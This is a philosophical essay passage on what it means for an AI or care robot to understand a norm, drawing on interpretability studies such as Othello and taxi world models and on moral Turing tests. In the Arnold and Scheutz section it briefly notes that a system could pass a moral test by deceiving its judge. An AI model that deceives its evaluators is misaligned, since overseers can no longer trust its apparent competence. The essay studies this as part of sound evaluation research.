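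A strict reading of the definition leaves no room for mistakes. If the robot spoke even once without the aunt's consent, the marker never meant consent. Sloman deals with error in a separate condition, that the machine can detect errors in its stored symbols and do something about them. If the form on file records consent but the aunt said no this morning, the robot should notice the conflict and find out which to reject.

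He lists about a dozen such conditions, but doesn't offer them as necessary and sufficient. Different people, animals and machines satisfy different subsets, and he thinks the ordinary word "understanding" isn't precise enough to settle which subset amounts to real understanding. This doesn't help a manager who has to say yes or no about one robot, but she can set the conditions for one target without claiming that they define the word.

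One of Sloman's conditions resembles Véliz's demand that reasons matter to the agent. He says that what we understand matters to us, and that merely storing information and executing instructions leaves this out. Véliz requires feeling, whereas Sloman asks for mechanisms that create, compare and change the machine's own goals. He thinks a machine without them could still understand well enough to be a slavish servant, but that nobody should trust it to mind children. A care robot's work is closer to the servant's when it carries tablets, and closer to minding children when it sits with confused residents all afternoon.

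### Harding's criteria: information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a shorter list of three criteria that researchers can apply to neural networks. The criteria are for judging when the internal activity of a network performing a task represents a property of the input.

- *Information*: the activity bears information about the property.
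- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activity could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding measures information as the amount by which the internal activity reduces our uncertainty about the property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activity, H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before we know h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the aunt is as likely to have consented as not, H(Z) is one bit. A marker that always matches whether she consented removes all of that uncertainty, and one unrelated to her consent removes none. In practice, Harding counts the information as present if a probe (a small classifier trained to read the property from the activity) succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on.

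Researchers test whether a model uses information about a property by erasing that information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using information about whether the subject is singular or plural, erasing that information should move both probabilities to around 50%. If it switched to "was" instead, the output would have changed, but this would not show that the model had used the information.

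The test for misrepresentation starts with an error the model makes. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing its internal state to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

Harding describes the criteria as building blocks of a theory of representation. They can't be enough for understanding, because a thermostat meets all three and few people would say it understands heat. Its metal strip carries information about the temperature and switches the heating on and off. If you hold a match to the strip, it misrepresents a cold room as a warm one.

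*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on a philosophical tradition in which understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. This grasp lets people cope with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different. That suggests two further conditions for an internal state to count as understanding. It has to be connected to related facts and norms, and it has to support right answers when the facts change.

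### Five conditions and five faulty robots

Each of the five conditions could fail while the other four hold. The care robot shows how.

The state must *carry information about the target*. Suppose an installer mixed up two room numbers, so the robot sets its marker for the aunt's consent from her neighbour's file. The robot checks the marker before every reply, and if an engineer sets it by hand to match what the aunt wants, every reply is correct. Without that correction, the marker reflects the neighbour's wishes instead of hers. A tester who visited in a week when both residents had refused consent would not notice the error.

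The system must *use the state*. A second robot has a marker that always matches the aunt's wishes. Each evening it writes a report on the day's conversations and correctly identifies which remarks it should have kept to itself, even in situations it has never met before. But during the day it chooses its replies using an old filter that only checks for unfamiliar faces, so the marker has no effect on what it says in conversation.

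The state must be *able to be wrong about the target*. Suppose the makers of a third robot decided that its job was to follow the tick box on the consent form, and trained and scored it on that. The box usually matches what the resident wants, so the robot's state carries information about consent. One day a nurse ticks the box on the wrong form, and the robot tells the aunt's nephew about her diabetes. By the makers' measure it did its job perfectly, and correcting its state to match the aunt's wishes would have lowered its score. Its state can be wrong only about the box, so it doesn't meet this requirement for understanding consent.

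The state must be *connected to related facts and norms*. A fourth robot keeps the diagnosis secret in every combination of visitors, consent and emergencies. When the nephew asks what the tablets are for, it tells him they are vitamins. It follows the norm about diagnoses but breaks the norm against lying, because nothing in it connects the two.

Finally, as long as the robot registers the facts correctly, its states must *support right answers when the facts change*. A fifth robot represents visitors, consent and emergencies accurately, but like LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, it relies on stored answers, looking up each combination in a table of cases from its training. The table has entries for visitors and for emergencies, but none for both at once. When the aunt collapses while her nephew is in the room, the robot registers everything correctly but can't determine what to tell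 the paramedic.

A representation can meet these conditions to different degrees. Nobody can say how many related norms the fourth robot would have to connect to pass, so a manager who wants a definite answer has to decide in advance which connections matter for her purposes.

### Whether a state has to be able to be wrong

The misrepresentation condition is the most disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain the reason for it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. A state that represented only such information could never misrepresent anything.

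Harding includes misrepresentation among the criteria for representation because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find this criterion redundant for their purposes. They ask whether a belief-like state is accurate, used, coherent and uniform. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so criteria for detecting representations don't need to include misrepresentation.

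The tick-box robot gives a reason to keep the condition when the target is a norm. It could have a twin with exactly the same wiring, whose makers trained it to respect what residents want and gave it the tick box as evidence. If the nurse ticks the wrong form, the twin makes a mistake about consent but the tick-box robot does not, because their makers trained them to do different things.

This also bears on Searle's complaint that a machine's purposes are really ours. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that a history of selection can give a state the function of representing something, and that training is a form of selection. If so, a trained robot's marker has a purpose that doesn't depend on how anyone reads it today. Searle could correctly reply that the makers chose the training. But parents and teachers choose much of a child's training too, and we don't conclude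 that the child's words mean nothing to the child.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding in large language models and tie each to a kind of mechanism. Their examples are mostly about landmarks, board games and arithmetic, so the care home case needs separate examples.

*Conceptual understanding* requires a single internal feature that connects the different ways a thing can appear. In neural networks, a feature is typically a direction in the space of possible internal activity. In 2024, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. It became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest activity only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the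 model said that it *was* the bridge. A care robot with a concept of consent would need one state that becomes active when the woman it cares for signs a form, nods, or says "you can tell my nephew", but not when she says nothing because she is tired.

*State-of-the-world understanding* requires links between features that reflect how things happen to be. Some links, such as the one between Marie Curie and physics, are fixed by the end of training. The network stores them in its connections, so activity in one feature produces activity in the other. Other links have to change with the situation. The robot might learn once that paramedics treat patients, but it has to keep updating its record of who is in the room and what the aunt allows.

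*Principled understanding* requires a circuit, a part of the network that computes the right answer for a whole class of cases. The clearest example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, or addition on a loop, like the hours on a clock. The loop had 113 steps, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles, which handles the wrapping. It did this only when the training penalised large connection weights, which discouraged storing many memorised sums.

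A care robot with principled understanding would compute its reply from the resident's interest in controlling information and from whether she has agreed to share it. It would use the same circuit whether the information concerned diabetes, a bank letter or a grandson's arrest. Such a circuit is much harder to find than one for addition, because 55 + 71 has an exact formula, while two experienced nurses may disagree about whether a fall in the bathroom counts as an emergency.

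The tiers and the five conditions correspond fairly well. A feature that the system uses can meet the conditions on information and use. Links between features supply the connections, and a circuit explains why the robot keeps giving right answers in new cases. Beckmann and Queloz add that a circuit formed in training is *crystallised*, because it no longer adapts. If a new manager announces on Monday that volunteers now count as staff, the robot needs *fluid* understanding, which means working out the new principle on the spot.

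### The Othello network

The best-known evidence that such states can form without anyone designing them comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares all over the board. The model still produced legal moves nearly every time, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. Games with that opening make up a quarter of all possible games.

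As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. Simple probes failed, but more complex ones classified each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%. A sceptic could object that these probes computed the board state themselves from other information in the model. Similarly, an expert could recover jet streams from the output of a climate model that may contain no variable for them, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams.

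Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues weakened this objection. They found that simple probes could read the board almost perfectly if they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Both teams also flipped or removed discs in the model's internal state without changing the list of moves, and the model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

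The model therefore meets the conditions on information and use, and the edits show what happens when its board is wrong. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found very similar internal boards in larger, more recent models. But there are signs that the model doesn't rely on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues noticed that it seemed to use the board less in the last few moves of a game. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that it also uses a collection of shortcuts, including a rule that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4, and neurons that track how late in the game it is. Othello also has only 64 squares and no hidden information, whereas the care robot has to deal with a nephew who may already know about the diabetes and be pretending that he doesn't.

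### The taxi model and its impossible streets

For two years, the standard counterexample was *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in which Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on the turns of taxi rides through Manhattan. The most accurate model, trained on random routes, made legal turns 99% of the time. The researchers then reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, adding a nonexistent street only when no real street could explain a turn. The map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations. The model also did much worse when it was forced to take detours.

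Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had the right map and just made occasional slips. They took correct routes, added random errors at the same rate as the model's, and reconstructed a map from the result. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the model's routes, and they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

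In late 2025, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* suggested that part of the problem might have another cause. The researchers trained new models on the same task and found that adding layers improved performance substantially. They also restricted the test to trips that needed no more planning than those in training, because a model's failure to plan a long route may look like an error in its map.

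In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the model that had learned from random routes and found a highly faithful map (*World Modeling in Transformers*). For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the model's internal activity whether the taxi was there. When they activated the state for one intersection and gave the model a turn, the state for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. The model also used the map. The researchers changed its internal position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether its next turn would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

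The impossible streets were in the map that people had reconstructed from the model's routes, not in the model itself. The model failed to keep track of where it was. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, so activating one partly activates others. In the test used to reconstruct the map, trips were typically 32 moves long, whereas the training rides started nine moves from their goal. When the model was far from the goal and many moves into a ride, the signal for its current position weakened, and it sometimes acted as if it were at a different intersection, making a turn that would have been legal there. In one common type of failure, removing the interference between patterns reduced the probability of an illegal move by 80%.

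This also explains why the test with random errors misled people. It ruled out random slips, but not systematic errors in tracking location, which can occur even when the map is good. Chen and colleagues had cited the impossible streets as a challenge to the claim that the model understood, which was reasonable given only the evidence from its routes.

The finding gives some support to Harding's misrepresentation criterion. The model failed because it represented the wrong position, and strengthening the signal for the true position improved its moves, which is the pattern her test is meant to detect. But the study covers only one model of one city, and two of its three authors had already argued that language models can understand.

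The care robot could fail in the same way. After an afternoon of visitors coming and going, it might still represent the norm perfectly but lose track of whether the nephew has left. Someone who only heard it disclose the diagnosis would conclude that it didn't understand the norm, and might retrain it on privacy when it needed help with tracking people. Some tracking errors wouldn't show in the robot's behavior. The taxi model stores intersections with the same legal turns close together, so most of its confusions do no harm. Similarly, the robot will usually keep the secret if it mistakes one nephew for another, but not if it mistakes a nephew for a nurse.

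### Representations that are correct but idle

The condition on use rules out a representation that has no effect. It is less clear whether a representation that guides only some activities counts as understanding.

The robot that writes evening reports is a case like this. Harding makes representation relative to a task, so she could say that the robot's marker represents consent when the robot writes reports but not when it talks. *Representation in large language models* objects that building tasks into the criteria makes claims about representation much less general, and so less useful as explanations. The manager's target is a norm about what to say in front of visitors, so she should care about the conversations.

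But a nurse can understand the norm against gossip and still break it. She may reproach herself in the evening, much as the robot does in its report. Her understanding still shapes how she gossips, though. She lowers her voice, leaves out the worst details and stops when the aunt wakes up. The robot's marker has no such influence on what it says. The condition should therefore require that the state affect the relevant activity, but not that it always override other influences.

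Language models are harder cases because several mechanisms work on the same answer at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". In research on syllogisms that they discuss, a model had a circuit that handled logical form correctly and influenced the answer, but mechanisms that respond to content often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Similarly, if the care robot's state for "no consent" is overridden whenever a visitor is friendly and asks twice, it would be wrong to say that the robot has no understanding of the norm, but it would be reckless to let it near the nephew. Beckmann and Queloz think that this mixture undermines trust, because one can't tell from a long run of good answers which mechanism produced them.

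### Whether the use condition makes this an account of ability

Chen and colleagues ask whether requiring a representation to affect behaviour implicitly adds an ability-based commitment to a model-based account. To some extent it does, because the condition that internal states support right answers when the facts change describes an ability. The functional account in this form is therefore a hybrid of the two.

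The condition on use is different because it concerns only how a system reaches its answers, regardless of how good they are. A poor chess player uses a representation of the board to choose her bad moves, and if you could erase the queen from it, she would play even worse. Similarly, a robot could get most scenes wrong and still use its marker for consent in all of them.

The two accounts also disagree about particular machines. Suppose a robot takes its replies from a table that covers every scene that will ever occur in this care home. On an ability-based account that asks only about those scenes, this robot understands the norm as well as a second robot that works out its replies from who is present and what the aunt wants. On the functional account, the first robot doesn't, because no state in it stands for the aunt's consent and guides the reply. The manager might not care about this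 difference if she were certain that the table was complete, but she can't be, because new visitors and residents keep arriving.

There is no reason to limit "use" to visible behaviour, which would turn a use condition into a pure test of ability. Sloman argues that using symbols internally, to store information, reason and make plans, comes before using them to communicate. If the robot's loudspeaker breaks at the aunt's bedside, it can't answer the nephew, but its marker for consent may still guide its choice of reply. In that case, the robot understands the norm as well as it did before.

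## Judging by behaviour that people perceive as understanding

A robot with a broken loudspeaker may understand a norm without anyone being able to tell, though some people will find that absurd. The aunt trusts the night nurse with the diagnosis without examining her internal states, because the nurse behaves discreetly and gives sensible reasons when asked. If conduct and reasons are enough for the nurse, it seems unfair to ask more of the robot. On this view, the manager can ignore internal states and ask whether the people who deal with the robot perceive it as understanding.

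### The same test for the nurse and the robot

In *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) accept that inner states may matter, but say that we have access only to performance when we judge the moral actions of humans or robots. We call a woman generous because she acts generously, and they ask why we should require anything else of a machine.

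In *The Functional Morality of Robots*, Johansson (2010) says we decide whether a human being is a moral agent by looking at how they behave and listening to their reasons, to determine whether they understood the situation properly. She thinks we should judge robots the same way, and hold a robot morally responsible for its actions if it passes a *moral Turing test*.

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the conversation is about right and wrong. But a machine whose answers were better than a person's would fail this version, because the judge could identify it. Allen and colleagues therefore proposed a *comparative* test, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does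 at least as well as the person. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm favour the comparative test because a robot that was only indistinguishable from a human might be as fallible as one.

Johansson argues that it is impossible to decide who understands a moral situation semantically and who understands it only syntactically, the distinction Searle drew with his Chinese room. She also uses two examples, a human mind transferred into a computer and aliens who are actually robots. In a care home version of the first, engineers might transfer the night nurse's mind into a computer, and she would go on giving the same answers for the same reasons. It would be strange to say that she stopped understanding privacy on the day of the transfer. In a version of the second, her colleagues might discover that she is an alien robot after years of praising and blaming her. They would hardly conclude that she had never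 understood anything.

The transfer example supports a behavioural test less than it seems to, because the engineers copied the organisation of the nurse's mind, and so a functionalist would also say that her understanding survived. If they had only recorded her answers and built a machine to play them back, few people would say that her understanding survived, even if the machine convinced everyone on the ward. People's intuitions about the alien differ, and Searle would say that it didn't understand if it ran on a formal program.

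The comparison with the nurse also overlooks the aunt's background knowledge. The aunt knows that the nurse is a human being who grew up among other people and has probably minded when someone repeated a secret of hers. In people, discreet behaviour and sensible reasons usually go with understanding. The aunt has no such background knowledge about the robot, so the same answers support a weaker conclusion, just as a high score in the bar exam means less when a language model earns it. However, engineers can record the robot's internal states while it works, in more detail than anyone can record the nurse's, so we have more evidence about the robot than its performance alone.

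Johansson's conclusion is about responsibility. The manager could reject it and still agree that the robot's behaviour and reasons show it understood the scene at the bedside.

### Three claims about perceived understanding

Someone who says that perceived understanding is enough could mean that it constitutes understanding, that it is evidence of understanding, or that it is good enough for practical purposes whether or not the robot understands.

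The first claim is hard to believe. Suppose the aunt is convinced that the robot understands her and her nephew is convinced it doesn't. If perception constitutes understanding, the robot both understands and doesn't, or it understands only for the aunt. Its understanding could also grow without any change in the robot. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reported an experiment in December 2024 in which researchers prompted some of about a hundred participants to see a mind in an AI system. These participants rated its mind at 2.98 on average, against 2.14 in the control group, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. They also held the AI somewhat more responsible for what had happened and the company somewhat less, but these differences were smaller and only just reached significance on one-sided tests, so they may not hold up. The shift in perceived mind was clear, though,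 and it would be odd if prompting the participants had made the AI understand more.

A defender could reply that only the judgments of well-informed observers who have watched the robot in many different scenes should count. This is sensible, but it turns the claim into the ability-based account, because the observers' perception is then only a way of measuring what the robot can do and no longer constitutes understanding.

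The second claim is much more plausible, because people notice when a conversation partner misses the point. Their impressions are good evidence to the extent that they depend on the machine's understanding rather than on something else, such as its voice.

Mark Coeckelbergh comes closest to the third claim. In *Moral appearances* (2010) he starts from the worry that morality may depend on emotions. He says that robots lack consciousness, mental states and feelings, and that it isn't clear how we could establish whether a robot had them. He thinks a robot that only followed rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. But engineers might build quasi-moral robots that learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because human morality also relies on appearances, as we can't directly inspect other people's feelings either.

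This argument is about how to live with robots, and it doesn't imply that a robot understands what it appears to be concerned about. The comparison with the nurse also leaves out a risk. A resident who sees concern in the robot's face will probably tell it more, so if the robot is bad at keeping secrets, the appearance of emotion makes things worse.

John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", which he defends in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), is easy to confuse with these views. Danaher holds that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves roughly like other beings that have it. He is asking what we owe the robot, for example whether it would be wrong to smash it. A baby has moral status without understanding any rule about medical confidentiality, so even if Danaher is right, the care home manager still doesn't know whether her robot understands one.

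### What leads people to see moral competence in a robot

If perceived understanding is to count as evidence, it matters what causes people to perceive it. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) divide moral competence into five elements and suggest what might lead people to credit a robot with each.

- *A system of norms.* The robot applies the right norms in the right context, picks up new ones, and changes their order of importance when the situation changes.
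- *A moral vocabulary.* It has words for norms, for violations and for responses to them, such as blaming, excusing and forgiving.
- *Moral cognition and affect.* It notices when someone breaks a norm, and takes account of what the person caused, intended and could have done instead.
- *Moral decision and action.* It looks for relevant information, weighs its options and settles on one, but can revise its choice when it learns something new.
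- *Moral communication.* It can criticise others, and it can justify, excuse or apologise for what it did itself.

Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, which has some rights and obligations and can be blamed, if those people perceive the first element and at least one of the others. This is a proposal, not an experimental result. They also state that their framework describes what ordinary people expect of one another and doesn't determine what "true" moral competence is.

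One of their examples shows how demanding those expectations can be. Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge that she did it intentionally. If you add that she was homeless and needed a shirt, it looks like theft. If you add that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, it looks like a mistake. A robot that blamed Sharon only in the first case would seem to understand something about blame, and a real ability would be producing that impression.

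Affect differs from the other elements. Malle and Scheutz think a robot's lack of feeling will hardly matter if its judgements respond to the right facts, but they expect trouble if it announces in a flat voice that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face. People expect outrage or concern, and may see its absence as a defect in whoever is judging. The robot's makers might therefore give it a more indignant tone, which would make it more acceptable without improving its judgement of the man. Speaking about a beaten child in the right tone is itself a norm, and a robot that follows it has learned something, but that norm is different from the one about hitting children.

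In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, Momen, De Visser and colleagues (2023) let people question Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues had trained to respond to moral questions. The researchers presented Delphi either as a humanlike robot or as a web client, and asked participants to find out whether it was morally competent and whether they could trust it. Participants rated both versions high on moral competence and trustworthiness. However, they faulted Delphi for being unable to justify its judgements, and had little intention of relying on such a machine in future.

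These people looked for reasons as well as verdicts, which is how Johansson says we judge one another. But they rated a machine as highly competent even though it had no reasons to offer. Explaining in one's own words why something is wrong is one of Hills's six abilities, and a machine that can't do it at all lacks part of what she means by understanding. So in this case people perceived more competence than the machine's demonstrated understanding supported. Today's chatbots will justify any answer on request, so people who question one no longer find the reasons missing, but a fluent justification may not describe what produced the answer.

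### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic moral Turing test. They used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the study is now mainly of interest for its method.

The researchers took ten short scenarios from earlier research by Aharoni and others. In some, a person did something morally wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money. In others, a person broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and picked the best answer for each scenario. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and they used its first answer each time. Its answers were slightly longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324 for the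 human answers.

The researchers then showed the ten pairs of answers to American adults, in a sample chosen to represent the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed 286 people's responses. In the first part, the participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the answers. For each pair they said which author seemed more intelligent, more virtuous, more trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. Each choice of the computer counted as −1 and each choice of the human as +1, so a participant's total on each question could range from −10 to +10.

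The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and for agreement with the answer, and −1 for virtue, trustworthiness, fairness and being a better person. A participant with a score of −3 might have chosen the computer five times, the human twice and neither three times. The preference for the computer was consistent but not overwhelming. Participants saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotionality or bias. Only seven guessed that some answers came from a machine. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test.

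In the second part, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but the median participant was right about seven pairs out of ten, and 80% of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the ordinary test. The share who identified the chatbot's answer ranged from 58% for a scenario about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. When participants said afterwards how they had told the answers apart, about 70% mentioned word choice and the same share mentioned length. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may also have helped people identify them, although they admit that they can't separate quality from style.

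The two results show why imitation is a poor measure of moral understanding. GPT-4 failed the imitation test partly because of its vocabulary, which has nothing to do with whether it understood why robbery is wrong. But its success in the comparative test doesn't establish much about understanding either. None of the ten questions was about whether the author understood the situation, and nearly everyone already knows that armed robbery is wrong. An answer to a question like that can sound wise without addressing an exception, a withdrawn consent or a visitor who may know more than he admits. The participants also couldn't ask a follow-up question.

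### When people know that a machine is answering

The undergraduates were weak competition for GPT-4. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, published in 2025, compared a later model, GPT-4o, with an expert ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the ethicist's.

People are less receptive to a machine's moral advice when they think about its source. Aharoni's participants had just preferred the computer's answers, but they were rather unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, rating their willingness at 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. In experiments reported in 2025, people were more averse to moral advice from an artificial adviser than from a human one, even when the advice was identical. They trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice sacrificed someone for the greater good.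 Even those who agreed with the artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser in future.

When a program gives the same advice as a person, it can be reasonable to rate the program's understanding lower, even if rating its advice lower would be prejudice, because the source affects what the words show about their author. When the aunt hears a nurse explain why privacy matters, she can assume a good deal about the nurse. When she learns that a program composed the same explanation from patterns in billions of sentences, she has reason to wonder how much of it the program could apply to her.

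Conversational style seems to affect people's judgements less than one might fear, at least when researchers vary one feature at a time. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants read a moral dilemma that either did or didn't involve life and death, followed by a chatbot's prewritten answer that either accepted a trade-off or refused to cause harm. They rated the chatbot's moral agency, capacity for moral emotions and trustworthiness on seven-point scales. Single conversational cues weren't enough to secure trust, but makers of commercial chatbots can combine many. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* lists emotional expressions, personal viewpoints and displays of confidence among the cues that lead users to see a model as humanlike. A robot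 can easily be made to sound confident whether or not it has checked the consent form.

### Block's machine that looks up every reply

In 1981, Block described a machine that would pass any Turing test of a given length by looking up its replies. A judge could open a conversation with only finitely many sensible sentences, and could say only finitely many sensible things after each reply. In principle, programmers could therefore list every sensible conversation of, say, an hour and store a good reply for each point in it. The machine would only find its place in the list, and Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all. He concludes that how a system produces its behaviour matters, though he doesn't claim that intelligence requires one particular kind of internal structure.

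Block's machine is a much bigger version of LOOK-UP, the table of falling times. Sloman objected that such tables might fail in tests nobody had run yet, but Block's machine can't fail within the hour because its list is complete. Anyone who holds that perceived understanding constitutes understanding has to say that the machine understands whatever the judge brings up, including grief and medical confidentiality.

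One reply is that the machine is physically impossible. If the judge has only 100 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different conversations after ten turns and 10⁸⁰ after forty, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Stuart Shieber has similarly argued that the size of the universe limits the length of the test any such machine could pass.

The reply supports the claim that behaviour is evidence of understanding. If no table can sustain a long and varied conversation, a machine that gets through one must be doing something more sophisticated than looking up answers, though the judge still doesn't know what. The reply doesn't save the claim that behaviour constitutes understanding, because Block's argument only requires a lookup-table machine to be conceivable.

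The reply works only for long conversations in which the judge is free to ask anything. Aharoni's test consisted of ten questions with one answer each, so a table of ten stored answers could have passed the comparative part with the same ratings. We know that GPT-4 wasn't such a table from how language models work, not from the ratings. The care home's manager could make the same mistake by judging the robot on a demonstration whose scenes its makers knew in advance.

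### Arnold and Scheutz's case for verification

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to basing an evaluation on imitation. A system can pass by deceiving the judge, and its reasoning can be inadequate even if its answers sound right. They call instead for verification, which would require designers to make the system transparent and have it represent explicitly how it uses norms to make decisions, so that people can check them. Scheutz had worked with Malle on what leads people to see moral competence in robots, so he presumably thinks such perceptions matter, but he and Arnold think they are the wrong thing to certify.

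*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the test as a good *sufficiency* test for whether an AI system acts morally, meaning that passing is enough to show that it does, but failing doesn't necessarily show that it doesn't. This would solve the problem of GPT-4's suspicious vocabulary but not the problem of deception, because a sufficiency test gives the wrong result when a machine passes that shouldn't. Acting morally may also require less than understanding does. If the robot keeps the aunt's secret every time, one could say that it acts rightly without deciding whether it knows why.

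A more practical reply to Arnold and Scheutz is that their standard requires something many machines don't have. A robot that runs on a large neural network may have no explicit representation of its norms to verify, and the home may have bought it from a company that won't allow anyone to inspect its workings. Behaviour is then the only evidence the manager can get. This is a reason to test behaviour well, and perhaps to buy a different robot, but a pleasant conversation still doesn't prove that the robot understands.

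### Moving triangles and robot dogs

People see minds where there are none. Heider and Simmel showed people geometrical shapes moving about, and the viewers described the shapes as having beliefs and desires. If people describe moving shapes this way, they will certainly do the same for a robot that turns its head towards the aunt and says her name.

People can also be poor at reading a machine's behaviour even when they try. *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* describes three experiments in which participants watched AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and had to say whether a human or a computer program was controlling it. Their answers were effectively guesses. The researchers concluded that people didn't have enough experience with robots to evaluate their behaviour accurately. Few people have lived with a care robot, even though many now talk to chatbots every day.

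The triangles are a weaker objection than they seem. They can't answer questions, so the impression of a mind would vanish as soon as anyone tried to talk to one. It's also doubtful that the viewers meant what they said. According to a common view in research on robots, people can attribute a belief to a machine without thinking that it really has one. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict what it will do. Someone who says "The vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen" may just mean that it will go there next.

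Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, disputes the common view that people can attribute mental states to robots without any commitment about whether those states are real. He argues that neither a statement nor any particular reaction can be what makes it true that someone has attributed a belief to a robot, because people can attribute beliefs without either. He proposes that there is no sharp line between attributing a mental state to a robot and having beliefs about whether the state is real. If so, it isn't clear how anyone could do the first without any commitment about the second.

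Datteri then distinguishes several attitudes that could explain the same remark. Suppose the aunt says that the robot knows she doesn't want her nephew told. She may believe that it literally knows this. She may think that something in the machine other than a mind makes her remark true. She may be talking as she would about a character in a novel, or have no opinion. Or she may have decided to talk this way because it helps her predict the robot, much as one accepts a premise for the sake of argument. He treats this last case separately because it rests on a decision rather than a belief about the robot.

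If every resident ticked "the robot understands me" on a questionnaire, the manager wouldn't know which of these attitudes each tick expressed. Residents who were speaking as if about a character in a novel weren't claiming that the robot understands, so their ticks aren't even weak evidence that it does. Some researchers doubt that the difference matters in practice, because they know of no evidence that people's beliefs about whether a robot really has a mind affect how they predict its behaviour. Datteri replies that the lack of evidence is a good reason to study the question.

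### Where perceived understanding might be enough

For some of the robot's work, the third claim looks right. When it chats with the aunt about her garden, what matters is mostly whether she enjoys the conversation and feels that it follows her. If she does, the manager has little reason to commission an inspection of its internal states. (Some people will still feel that there is something sad about the arrangement, but they would probably feel that whatever the inspection found.)

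The diagnosis norm is different because the aunt forms her impression while things are going well. She sees the robot refuse to answer her nephew, but she isn't in the corridor when a friendly visitor asks it the same question about her. Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that researchers' questionnaires measure whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them. The aunt might be sure that the robot knows her wishes and still have no idea what it will do when a visitor insists. For deciding whether to install a robot, which is one of Datteri's examples, it is more useful to ask people how they expect it to behave.

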